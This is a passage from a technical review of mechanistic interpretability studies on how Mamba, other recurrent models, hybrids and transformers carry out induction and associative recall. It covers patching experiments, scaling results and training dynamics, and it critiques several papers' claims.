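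The bump in Mamba's loss is equally hard to interpret. It could mark when the model learns to recall, or it could include the same step of guessing among the values. Hyena's result suggests that a model can also learn recall without a bump, so whether the loss has a bump doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Learning a language from examples

Associative recall requires a model to retrieve a single stored fact. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that also requires statistics. Each sequence contains strings from one randomly generated automaton, a simple machine that moves between states and emits a symbol at each move. The model must predict the next symbol, and because the test automata are new, it must work out their rules from the context.

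Transformers did much better than the recurrent and convolutional models, including LSTMs, even when the architectures did about equally well on simpler tasks such as associative recall. Models whose recurrence does not adapt to the input did worst. The transformers' advantage is surprising in one respect, because recurrent networks are in theory well suited to tracking the state of an automaton, and limited-precision transformers cannot track some automata at all.

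The transformers solved the task with what Akyürek and colleagues call n-gram heads. These work like the induction heads Edelman and colleagues found in transformers trained on Markov chains, but they match on several tokens instead of one.

Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads directly into other architectures. This improved the recurrent and convolutional models on the automata. It also lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of language models with 340 million parameters on ordinary text by up to 6.7%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats. The recurrent models had evidently not developed an equally good substitute by themselves, and this was hard to predict from their performance on simple recall.

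### Patching at the key, the value and the query

A more basic limitation of recall scores is that very different computations can produce the same score. A model could attach each key to its value as it reads and look up the pair later, or it could keep them separate and connect them only when the query arrives.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, used activation patching to tell them apart. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures on associative recall with 32 key-value pairs, a vocabulary of 8,192 and a single query. The widths were 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, and they searched over learning rates for each. Besides attention, Mamba, H3 and Hyena, they included three other designs:

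- Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention.
- DeltaNet is a recurrent model that replaces the value stored under a key instead of adding to it.
- BaseConv mixes positions only by convolution.

In a sequence with the pairs *lamp frog* and *salt door*, followed by the query *lamp*, the key is the first *lamp*, the value is *frog*, and the next key is *salt*. Arora and colleagues replaced the key with another token, removing the information the model needs. They then restored the original vector at one position in the input to the second layer and measured the probability of *frog*.

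If restoring the vector at *frog* recovers the answer, the first layer must have copied *lamp* to that position, as a previous-token head does. If restoring the vector at the query recovers it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If restoring the vector at the key recovers it, the information has not moved yet and the second layer does the entire retrieval.

The table shows the probability of the correct answer in per cent for models of width 256.

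| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | **100.0** | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | **98.5** | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | **90.3** |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | **84.7** |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | **29.9** |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
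| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The Attention and Based models store information about the key at the value token's position, as the two-layer circuit predicts. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena already have the answer at the query position before the second layer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. BaseConv and H3 hardly learned the task, so they have no recall mechanism to analyze.

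The division held at almost every width where a model worked. The one clear exception was Mamba at width 32, whose second layer did the whole task. Restoring the key in that model raised the probability to 70.9%, close to the intact model's 74.4%.

If a model retrieves directly within one layer, it should not need a second. Arora and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models. Mamba at width 256 reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer, compared with 91.25% with two, whereas attention and Based both failed with one layer.

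### Inside the Mamba layer

Patching between layers showed that Mamba's first layer retrieves the answer, but not how, because it treats each layer as a single step. Arora and colleagues therefore tested individual components. They shortened Mamba's convolution from its usual four positions to three, two and one, and also removed it. Models with a convolution length of two or more learned the task, while a length of one, which gives no access to the previous token, resulted in near-zero accuracy. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. Hyena has a short convolution and still did poorly, so having one is not enough.

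Next they corrupted the key again and restored the output of the convolution inside each Mamba layer, one position at a time. They did this for all the Mamba models in their search, ten of which had learned the task to some degree. In nine of the ten, the convolution in the first layer carried information about the key to the position of the *next key*. In the example, information about *lamp* and *frog* is therefore combined at *salt*. The tenth model, of width 32, moved the key information to the value's position in the second layer.

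This placement is strange but possible, since a convolution over four positions reaches from *salt* back to *lamp*. A convolution over two positions does not reach that far, but models with that length also worked, so they presumably joined the pair at the value. Joining the pair at the next key is probably a tendency that longer convolutions allow, and the task does not require it.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how the rest of the layer can finish the job. They strip a one-layer Mamba down to a convolution of length two and a state that never fades. The convolution gives the layer both the current token $x_t$ and the previous one, $x_{t-1}$. The layer then adds the current token to the state with the previous one as its label:

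$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t\, x_{t-1}^\top .$$

After *lamp, frog, salt, lamp*, and leaving out the start of the text, the state is

$$h = \text{frog}\;\text{lamp}^\top + \text{salt}\;\text{frog}^\top + \text{lamp}\;\text{salt}^\top .$$

The layer reads the state by multiplying it by the vector for the current token, *lamp*. If the three word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the first term gives *frog* and the other two are zero, so a single layer computes the induction rule.

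Giving every token its own direction would take as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. A real model has to let the vectors overlap a little. If each pair of words has a dot product of 0.1, reading the state gives *frog* plus 0.1 of *salt* and 0.1 of *lamp*. With more pairs in the state, there are more of these errors, but they partly cancel when their signs are random. Koren and colleagues prove that recall works with high probability if the state size per channel times the embedding width, $N D$, grows in proportion to

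$$(\text{number of facts}) \times \log V .$$

Doubling the number of facts doubles the memory needed, but increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to a million also only doubles it. A matching lower bound has been proven, and it grows at the same rate as the simple bit count. For associative recall, this circuit's use of the state is therefore within a constant factor of the most efficient method possible.

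To check that trained models do something similar, they projected the state of a trained Mamba back into the vocabulary. The raw state had no visible structure, but the projection closely resembled a table of the keys and values in the context. This agrees with the patching results about what Mamba stores, but does not show at which position the layer wrote each pair.

### Does Mamba need the convolution?

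Okpekpe and Orvieto found almost the opposite of what Arora and colleagues reported. Their one-layer Mamba scored 99%, and 98% after they removed the convolution. Removing another component, the gate, also left it at 98%. Attention, on the other hand, did benefit from a convolution:

| One-layer attention model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No convolution | 2% |
| Convolution on the queries | 2% |
| Convolution on the keys | 99% |
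| Convolution on the values | 99% |
| Convolution on all three | 99% |

The results for queries and keys fit the theorem of Maitra, Sood and colleagues that shifting the queries alone is not enough. The result for values is harder to explain. If the convolution only looks backwards, the keys still contain no information about the previous token, so the model must connect key and value some other way, perhaps after the attention step.

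Mamba without a convolution has another way to connect neighbouring tokens. Each new token multiplies the whole state by its own $\bar{A}_t$, so what remains of *lamp* in the state depends partly on the tokens that came after it. An attention score between two tokens does not depend on other tokens in this way. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not trace how their model used the state, so it is unknown whether the model connects neighbouring tokens this way.

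Boesch and Wee tested the disagreement directly, using one-layer models that each had a state of 1,024 numbers and had to recall 32 pairs. The convolution adds no state, so extra memory cannot explain any benefit from it. Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet whose state can also decay.

| Model | No convolution | With convolution | No convolution, best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.870 |
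| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.172 |

A better learning rate closed much of the gap for Gated DeltaNet. It hardly helped Mamba-2, but Boesch and Wee tried only three rates, and their version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one. With a width of 128 and a larger state, every model they tried solved every version of this task. These results fit Okpekpe and Orvieto's finding that a well-tuned Mamba can work without the convolution.

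Arora and colleagues' models failed without a convolution even at a width of 256, and the amount of training may be part of the reason. Arora and colleagues scored one answer per sequence over 16 passes through 100,032 sequences, or about 1.6 million answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto made 50 passes through 100,000 sequences with a query for every pair, which gives 20 million answers for four pairs and 320 million for 64. There is strong evidence that the convolution makes recall much easier to learn, especially with a small state, but the claim that Mamba cannot learn recall without it is too strong.

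### When the key and value are not neighbours

In associative recall, the value always comes right after the key, which suits a short convolution well. In language, the distance between related words varies. To work out who had the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a reader has to connect "John" and "chicken", which have one word between them. If the sentence began "John decided to have chicken", there would be three.

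Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to include this kind of variation. A random grammar generates each text as a tree, with some tokens as parents of others. After the text, the model receives one token and has to predict its parent. The grammar used 20 tokens, and each rule produced up to five symbols, so the distance between parent and child could vary.

Some pairs are more common than others under the grammar, so a model can guess fairly well even with the key corrupted. To check that the models had learned more than which pairs are common, Arora and colleagues held back a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training. Attention with a width of 256 reached 68% on these pairs, against 96% on familiar ones. Mamba also generalised to some extent, but less well than attention and, at three of the five widths, less well than H3. Memorisation therefore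 accounts for part of the scores on this task.

When training included all pairs, Mamba was the best architecture or tied for best at every width. Patching showed largely the same division between architectures as before, with more variation. Attention, Based and, this time, BaseConv stored the key at the value, while the other models mostly retrieved directly in the first or second layer.

Surprisingly, Mamba still learned this task after Arora and colleagues removed its convolutions. At a width of 256 it scored 93.4%, ahead of Based at 92.2% and BaseConv at 89.7%, but its mechanism changed. Restoring the vector at the *value* now recovered most of the performance, which means that the first layer attached the key to the value and the second layer looked it up. This is the same two-layer arrangement as in a transformer, with Mamba's recurrence performing both steps.

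The recurrence can do what a previous-token head does, even over varying distances. In the standard Mamba, the convolution seems to learn this function first because it is easier to train. The same architecture can therefore learn either mechanism, depending on the task and on whether an easier one is available.

### What counts as induction

Arora and colleagues first conclude that Mamba does not solve associative recall by induction, because it stores nothing at the value between the layers. They then adopt a broader definition of induction, in which the model first brings the key and value together at some position and later retrieves the value from there. After looking inside the layer, they conclude in the same paper that Mamba does solve the task by induction.

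Under the strictest definition, Mamba cannot have induction heads, because an induction head is an attention head and Mamba has none. The behavioural definition of Olsson and colleagues can be extended to Mamba, because a state-space layer also outputs a weighted sum over earlier positions, and the weights can be treated as an attention pattern. Trockman and colleagues plotted these patterns and found that after their initialisation, the pattern for associative recall looked more like that of an induction head, though less clearly than for copying. But the prefix-matching score counts only the weight on the token after the earlier match. In nine of the ten Mamba models that Arora and colleagues examined, the key and value were combined one position after that token, so a layer that recalls perfectly could score near zero.

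The two-stage definition avoids this problem but excludes very little, because any model that recalls arbitrary pairs has to combine the key with the value somewhere and use the result later. It is more useful to find out where this happens and which component does it. Mamba and a transformer follow the same rule and carry out the two steps in the same order, but a transformer needs two attention layers, one for each step, while Mamba can do both in a single layer.

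DeltaNet and Hyena both retrieve the answer directly at the query, as Mamba does, but Arora and colleagues did not patch inside either model's layers. For these two models, "direct retrieval" therefore describes only where the answer is when the second layer begins, and the mechanism inside the layers remains an open question.

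## Mamba and other recurrent language models trained on text

The small recurrent models in the recall experiments were trained on a single task. A language model trained on ordinary text might repeat phrases by a different method, so several groups have examined the internals of pretrained recurrent models, mostly versions of Mamba.

### Tracing induction through Mamba-130M

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied Mamba-130M, a released model with 24 layers and 130 million parameters. They used path patching and measured how much the correct token's logit fell when they replaced one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt.

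The prompts consisted of random tokens in the pattern A B ... A, such as *lamp, frog, salt, ..., lamp*. The second *lamp* came 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens after the first, and there were 128 prompts for each condition. In the corrupted prompts, another token replaced *frog* or the first *lamp*.

1. **Find the layer.** The researchers replaced one layer's state just before the second *lamp*, without letting the change pass through the states of other layers. At layer 17, this lowered the logit of *frog* by 8.1 to 10.2. At layer 20, it lowered the logit by 0.7 to 2.0, and the effect shrank as the two *lamps* moved further apart.

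2. **Find the position.** Each token adds something to layer 17's state after passing through the layer's short convolution. The researchers replaced these inputs one position at a time. Replacing the input at *salt* lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8, while replacing the input at *frog* changed it by 0.01 at most.

3. **Find the ingredients.** They then replaced vectors before the convolution. Corrupting *frog* at its own position lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2, and corrupting the first *lamp* at its position lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4. The vector at *salt* itself hardly mattered.

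Layer 17's convolution therefore combines *lamp* and *frog* at the position of *salt*, and the state carries the pair from there to the second *lamp*. Lowering a token's logit by 9 divides its odds by about 8,000, so layer 17 is clearly important.

The role of the other layers is less clear. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe most of them as irrelevant, but replacing the state of layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at distances of 64 and 128, as much as replacing layer 20's state did at any distance. These drops also can't be read as shares of a total, because at a distance of 32, replacing one input to layer 17's state lowered the logit by 16.8, while replacing the whole state lowered it by only 8.7. Different random prompts or different permitted paths might explain this.

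If a layer before 17 had moved *lamp* to the position of *frog*, as a previous-token head does, corrupting *lamp* in the third step would have had its main effect at *frog*, but the effect there never exceeded 1.5. Layer 17 therefore both joins the pair and holds the state that supplies the answer, which agrees with the single-layer retrieval that Arora and colleagues found in small Mamba models.

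All three steps concern what the layer stores. They do not test how the second *lamp* selects *frog* from everything else in the state. The natural next experiment would be to patch the vector that reads the state at that position.

### Storage one position late

A transformer with the standard circuit combines the pair at *frog*, while Mamba-130M combines it one token later. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one pattern.

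| Position | Two-layer transformer circuit | Layer 17 of Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| first *lamp* | holds *lamp* | holds *lamp* |
| *frog* | a previous-token head adds *lamp* | adds nothing to the state that the prediction needs |
| *salt* | plays no part | the convolution combines *lamp* and *frog* and writes them to the state |
| tokens in between | play no part | the state carries the pair forward |
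| second *lamp* | an induction head attends to *frog* and copies it | the layer reads *frog* from its state |

One sentence in *Towards Universality* places the merger at *frog*, but the measurements consistently point to *salt*.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, since both join a token to the one before it, store the result and look it up later. They call this comparison qualitative, because they did not measure how similar the circuits are.

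The pattern matches nine of the ten small Mamba models that Arora and colleagues examined, which combined the key and value at the next key. In that task, the token after a value was always another key, so the models might have been using keys as markers. The random tokens given to Mamba-130M have no such roles, so the position after the value seems to matter in itself. The pattern is also not limited to models trained on recall.

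Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown why Mamba does this. The delay need not make its predictions worse, because the second *lamp* can come right after *frog* at the earliest, and a Mamba layer updates its state before reading from that state. This would explain why the delay can persist through training, but not why training favors it.

### Finding the right name

The same shift appears in indirect object identification, a task that requires more than repeating a pair. A text might introduce Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then say that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model has to supply "Lucas", the only name not repeated.

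In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters that got about 96% of their prompts right. To find where information moves between positions, they replaced the input to every layer's convolution with its value from a corrupted prompt. They then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%.

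They always restored layer 39 first, and every set that worked included layers 15 and 39. Layer 0 had looked important when they removed whole layers, but 82% of the sets did not include it. This layer probably processes each token in place and moves little information between tokens.

They next compared what each token added to layer 39's state with the state at other positions. The contributions that persisted came one token after each name. Either an earlier layer had already moved information about the names one token later, or layer 39 was moving it itself. To find out which, they separately ablated the four parts of layer 39's convolution, which read the current token and the three before it. The part that reads the previous token mattered most at the position after a name, so layer 39 moves the information itself.

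Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain the shift either. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found it in Mamba-130M on a version of this task, again by patching. The shift therefore appears in two tasks and two sizes of pretrained Mamba, though both models had the same architecture and training data.

The model has to pick the name that was not repeated, so the circuit is not simply an induction circuit. But layer 39 contains fairly simple representations of the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could make the model output a different name by adding and subtracting average activations. The first and second mentions of a name needed different vectors, so the state distinguishes a name that has appeared once from one that has been repeated.

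### Gather heads and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary benchmarks. It focused on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which state-space models do worse than their general knowledge would suggest. To answer a question, a model must know the right option and retrieve its letter from the prompt.

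They found that two kinds of head cooperate on the retrieval:

- A gather head collects the contents of a segment at its last token. In a multiple-choice question, it brings the letter and text of each option together at the line break that ends it.
- An aggregate head, in a later layer, works from the end of the prompt. It attends to these line breaks, gives the most weight to the one for the correct option, and copies what it needs from there.

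State-space models replace attention with weighted sums over earlier positions. Mamba-2 divides these sums into heads. Bick and colleagues treated each channel of the original Mamba as a small head.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with two state-space models. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba design. Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2 and was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a process called distillation.

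They removed layers from the end of each model until MMLU accuracy collapsed, then put back the layer whose removal caused the collapse. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the heads or channels that seemed essential: one gather and one aggregate head in Llama, one gather and two aggregate heads in Llamba, and four channels of each kind in Falcon-Mamba. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 25.

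| Model | Both kinds kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Scores on tests that mainly require knowledge hardly changed in most of these cases. Bick and colleagues write that removing either kind reduces accuracy to near chance, but this is true only of Llama. The two state-space models kept an accuracy of 36 to 42% with one kind missing, so some other part of the model must have partly replaced it.

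As a further test, they let the remaining gather heads attend only within their own segment and the remaining aggregate heads attend only to the final tokens of the segments. Accuracy stayed the same in all three models, which is good evidence that the heads work as described.

Llamba's critical heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17, but Llamba was trained to imitate Llama layer by layer. Falcon-Mamba, whose critical channels are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, is much better evidence that a recurrent model can develop this arrangement without copying a transformer.

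Pruning also makes the heads look more necessary than they are in the full model. Unpruned Llama recalled one entry from a made-up dictionary of 20 with 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

### Where state-space models fall short

Falcon-Mamba and Llamba spread their attention more smoothly than Llama does. Their gather heads pick up tokens from outside the segment, and their aggregate heads also attend to the neighbours of the tokens they need. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which makes it hard to change sharply from one token to the next.

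These models therefore need more heads to do the same work. Disabling 30 retrieval heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 60.7% to 58.1% in Llamba-8B. Disabling them still raised Llamba's perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, from 4.1 to 7.4.

There is some doubt about which heads were disabled in Llama. The published ranking of 50 heads for Llama-3.1-8B contains no head number above 23, although each layer has 32 heads. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the list may belong to a smaller model.

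Bick and colleagues ran a more direct test on another version of Llamba, in which each layer had learned separately to imitate the matching layer in Llama. This version scored 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then swapped in Llama's original layers one at a time, without further training. Most swaps barely changed the score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring just one aggregate head in that layer raised the score to 44%, and restoring a second brought it to 50%.

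Hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, seem to rely on attention for retrieval. In Zamba2-7B, the researchers blocked nine attention heads at the last position only, so the heads could still gather information earlier in the text. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The state-space layers did not make up for the lost retrieval.

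### Is this induction?

Gathering and aggregating has the same basic structure as the induction circuit. In both, an earlier head brings related tokens together at one position, and a later head finds that position and copies from it. A previous-token head resembles a gather head whose segment is only two tokens long.

An induction head matches the current token to an earlier copy of it, but the aggregate head has to match on meaning, because the current token at "Answer:" in a multiple-choice question does not appear in the correct option. The aggregate head also retrieves a letter from the start of the segment rather than the token that follows a match.

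The made-up dictionary task is much closer to induction. The prompt lists entries such as "scallops:84" and then repeats "scallops", and the model has to give 84. The same aggregate head contributes to this task and to MMLU. Bick and colleagues identified their heads by ablation rather than by prefix matching, so some of them may also be induction heads.

They see a conflict with Arora and colleagues, who reported that transformers and Mamba solve recall differently, and they attribute it to the small models and synthetic task. The length of the segments could matter at least as much. A Mamba convolution reaches back only three tokens, which is enough to join *lamp* and *frog* within one layer. An answer option is often longer, so the model has to combine its tokens by other means before a later layer can use it. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolutions from small Mamba models,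 those models also split recall across two layers.

### Hybrids that keep only the retrieval heads

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested whether a hybrid needs only the few attention heads that may give transformers their advantage over recurrent models. They used Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads, and ranked the heads by how much removing each one hurt dictionary recall. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

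The table gives some of the results as percentages. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages. The average covers five tasks that depend on retrieval, including the three shown, and is relative to the original model's score.

| Attention heads kept | MMLU | SWDE | Dictionary recall | Average relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
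| 10 | 42.1 | 71.1 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 43.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| original model | 46.0 | 78.6 | 99.3 | 100 |

Ten heads, 2% of the total, recovered most of the loss. Knowledge scores matched the original model's even with no attention heads. A smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results.

The average is somewhat inflated because it includes the dictionary task used to choose the heads. Without that task, the hybrid with ten heads scores 93% of the original and the one with none scores 66%, so just ten heads still produce a large gain.

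Choosing the right heads also mattered more than having many. Hybrids that kept 128 heads, in whole attention layers at regular intervals, scored between 89% and 98% depending on which layers they kept.

Bick and colleagues repeated the ablations on a hybrid with 20 preserved heads to see whether retrieval stayed in them. Eleven of the 20 were crucial for dictionary recall, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. The recurrent heads therefore take over a small part of the retrieval, but most of it stays in the heads preserved from the transformer.

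Because attention handles retrieval, the recurrent heads can also work with less memory. Shrinking their state from 64 to 8 numbers per channel lowered the relative average from 95.8% to 90.0%. At 4,096 tokens, a hybrid with the smaller state and 2% of the attention heads needs 11 megabytes of memory per text, compared with 134 for the original. The headline score of 95% applies only to the larger state.

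The study did not test whether the retained heads are induction heads. Dictionary recall would tend to select induction heads, because it rewards finding an earlier copy of a word and reading what followed. Prefix-matching scores for the ten retained heads would be easy to compute and would show how many of them are induction heads.

### Similar states are weak evidence

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (February 2026) take a different approach to induction in Mamba in an appendix to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They fed the model repeated sequences and compared its states at matching positions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

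The matching states were very similar, which they interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern. They also conclude that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before induction appears, and that induction then strengthens as the state grows. They cite Olsson and colleagues for the transformer half of this comparison and report no transformer measurements of their own.

High similarity can arise without any induction. Two matching positions have the same current token, and usually the same few tokens before it, so the model writes similar things to its state at both. A recurrent state also carries much of its content from one position to the next. Suppose two states share a component of length $s$, and each also has a component of length 1 at right angles to everything in the other. Their cosine similarity is

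$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+1},$$

which is 0.5 for $s=1$, 0.9 for $s=3$ and 0.99 for $s=10$. If the shared part grows as the text gets longer, similarity rises even though the model has learned nothing about the repetition.

Comparing non-matching positions the same distance apart would help to rule this out. Even then, similarity would show only that the state contains a trace of the repetition, which the model might not use. Patching tests whether the model uses it directly, by changing the state and measuring the effect on the prediction. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso give the same warning about their own similarity plots and rely on ablation to decide between their two explanations.

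The patching results also cast doubt on the claim about longer contexts. Mohan and colleagues did their interpretability work mainly on Mamba-130M, the same model in which Wang, Ge and colleagues traced the circuit. In that model, replacing layer 17's state caused a drop of 9.7 when the two copies of A were 8 tokens apart and 8.4 when they were 128 apart, so induction was evidently already working at the shortest distance. Longer texts might still make the model more confident, but similarity between states cannot establish that.

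### RWKV, xLSTM and DeltaNet

There is much less evidence about other pretrained recurrent models. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared the features inside RWKV, Mamba and the transformer Pythia, using models with 130 to 169 million parameters. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into components that ideally each respond to one kind of input.

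Researchers matched each feature in Pythia with the most strongly correlated feature in another model. The average correlation was 0.74 for Mamba, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. RWKV scored slightly lower than Mamba, perhaps because of how the autoencoders trained.

These models therefore represent many of the same things, but this is little evidence about how they perform induction. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, and two models can both represent *lamp* and *frog* while connecting them in different ways. The researchers did not trace a circuit in RWKV.

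We found no study that traces an induction circuit in a pretrained RWKV, DeltaNet or xLSTM model (xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM). Arora and colleagues' patching experiments on DeltaNet cover only small models trained on recall. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a similar gap for a related mechanism, function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Researchers had found them only in transformers, so the study looked for them in Mamba and in hybrids.

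### Is there a phase change in recurrent pretraining?

We found no study showing an induction phase change during the pretraining of a recurrent language model. The circuit in Mamba-130M and the retrieval heads in Falcon-Mamba were both found in finished models, so neither result shows whether the mechanism formed suddenly or gradually.

Mohan and colleagues report that Mamba's performance jumped abruptly by 0.18 at epoch 132 of training. They interpret the jump as grokking, a delayed switch from memorising the training data to generalising. They do not connect it with copying, and training on the same data more than a hundred times is very different from training on each text once.

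One obstacle is a lack of early checkpoints. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that induction heads form in transformers somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion training tokens. It also reports that Pythia was the only released family with checkpoints early enough to study this. The first checkpoint of OLMo, another open family of transformers, comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

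Settling the question will therefore probably require training a recurrent model and saving checkpoints often. The loss on repeated random tokens and the in-context learning score don't depend on attention heads, so both would work for Mamba without modification. Repeating the path patching at each checkpoint would show whether either metric changes abruptly when a layer starts to store pairs in its state.

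## Released transformers: timing and share of in-context learning

Researchers first looked for induction heads in released transformers in 2022, when Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two similar open model families with feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues published his results with their own paper.

Lieberum looked for heads that attend to the earlier B and raise its logit, and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. Two examples are head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. When the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* appeared twice, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

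Lieberum called these heads only "potential" induction heads. The test measured attention and logits without ablation, so it could not show how much the models rely on these heads. It also could not distinguish the usual circuit from the position-based one in GPT-2.

Lieberum also found that a model easily learns induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, just enough for A B A B. Lieberum argued that the minimum context depends on how useful induction is for the data and not on the model.

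### Three models with a billion parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked the attention heads of three released models through training. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B were trained on what Xu describes as DCLM, a collection of filtered web text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 1 billion for each token.

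The study compares induction heads with attention sinks. Many heads in trained models put a lot of attention on the first token regardless of the text, because a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to its function.

Xu measured induction and attention sinks on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, each with a pair A B in the middle and a second A later on. A head's selectivity for a target token is its attention from the second A to that token, divided by its average attention to the other positions. A head passes the induction test if its selectivity for B is at least 50. It counts as an attention sink if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30 and higher than for any other pattern.

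These thresholds are less strict than they sound. If a head gives the target a share $a$ of its attention and there are 255 other positions, its selectivity is $255a/(1-a)$. A share of 16% is enough for a head to count as an induction head, and 11% can be enough for it to count as a sink.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint examined | 2 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
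| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Sinks at the end of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The induction circuit had reached its final size of three to six heads by the dates in the second row. In the two DCLM models, sinks took 11 and 21 times as many tokens to make up half of all heads.

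The share of sinks grew gradually in Pythia and OLMoE, but in OLMo it jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at the next checkpoint. OLMo and OLMoE supposedly had the same data, so Xu concludes that architecture also affects the shape of the change. This is only suggestive, because each model was trained once. The jump in OLMo could also have taken up to 147 billion tokens, about 70 times as long as the phase change in the original small models.

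Xu argues that "the induction phase transition" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the formation of induction heads or to the later spread of sinks. This ambiguity matters for anyone who dates the transition by a general change in attention patterns, but less for Olsson and colleagues, who defined their phase change by the in-context learning score. Xu did not measure that score or the loss bump, so we cannot tell from this study whether either coincides with the formation of induction heads in these models.

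The dates for induction are also upper limits. OLMoE already had its induction heads at the first checkpoint. Of OLMo's three final heads, one had passed the threshold by OLMo's first checkpoint and a second by 10 billion tokens. In Pythia, the strongest final head had a selectivity of 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, and the main series has no checkpoint in between. A separate check in the same study, however, found a head with a selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens. The table is therefore poor evidence that induction forms later on DCLM than on the Pile.

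### Heads that change function

The number of induction heads stayed fairly stable after they formed, but many of the early heads were replaced by others. Xu compared the first heads to pass the threshold with those above it at the end, dividing the number in both groups by the number in either. The result was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. The selectivities of the two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

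Xu tested whether former induction heads still mattered by zeroing them in the finished models. Pythia's had become attention sinks, and removing them made no difference. One in OLMoE had started attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it lowered accuracy on the synthetic task by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that the intact models got only 4–5% right. Another OLMoE head had always attended to the earlier copy and had never shown the induction pattern. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

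Xu explains this by saying that finding the earlier copy is a step in the induction circuit. That is true of the position-based version, but the standard circuit attends directly to B. The ablations do show that induction can depend on heads that a prefix-matching test misses, though it is still unclear what these heads contribute.

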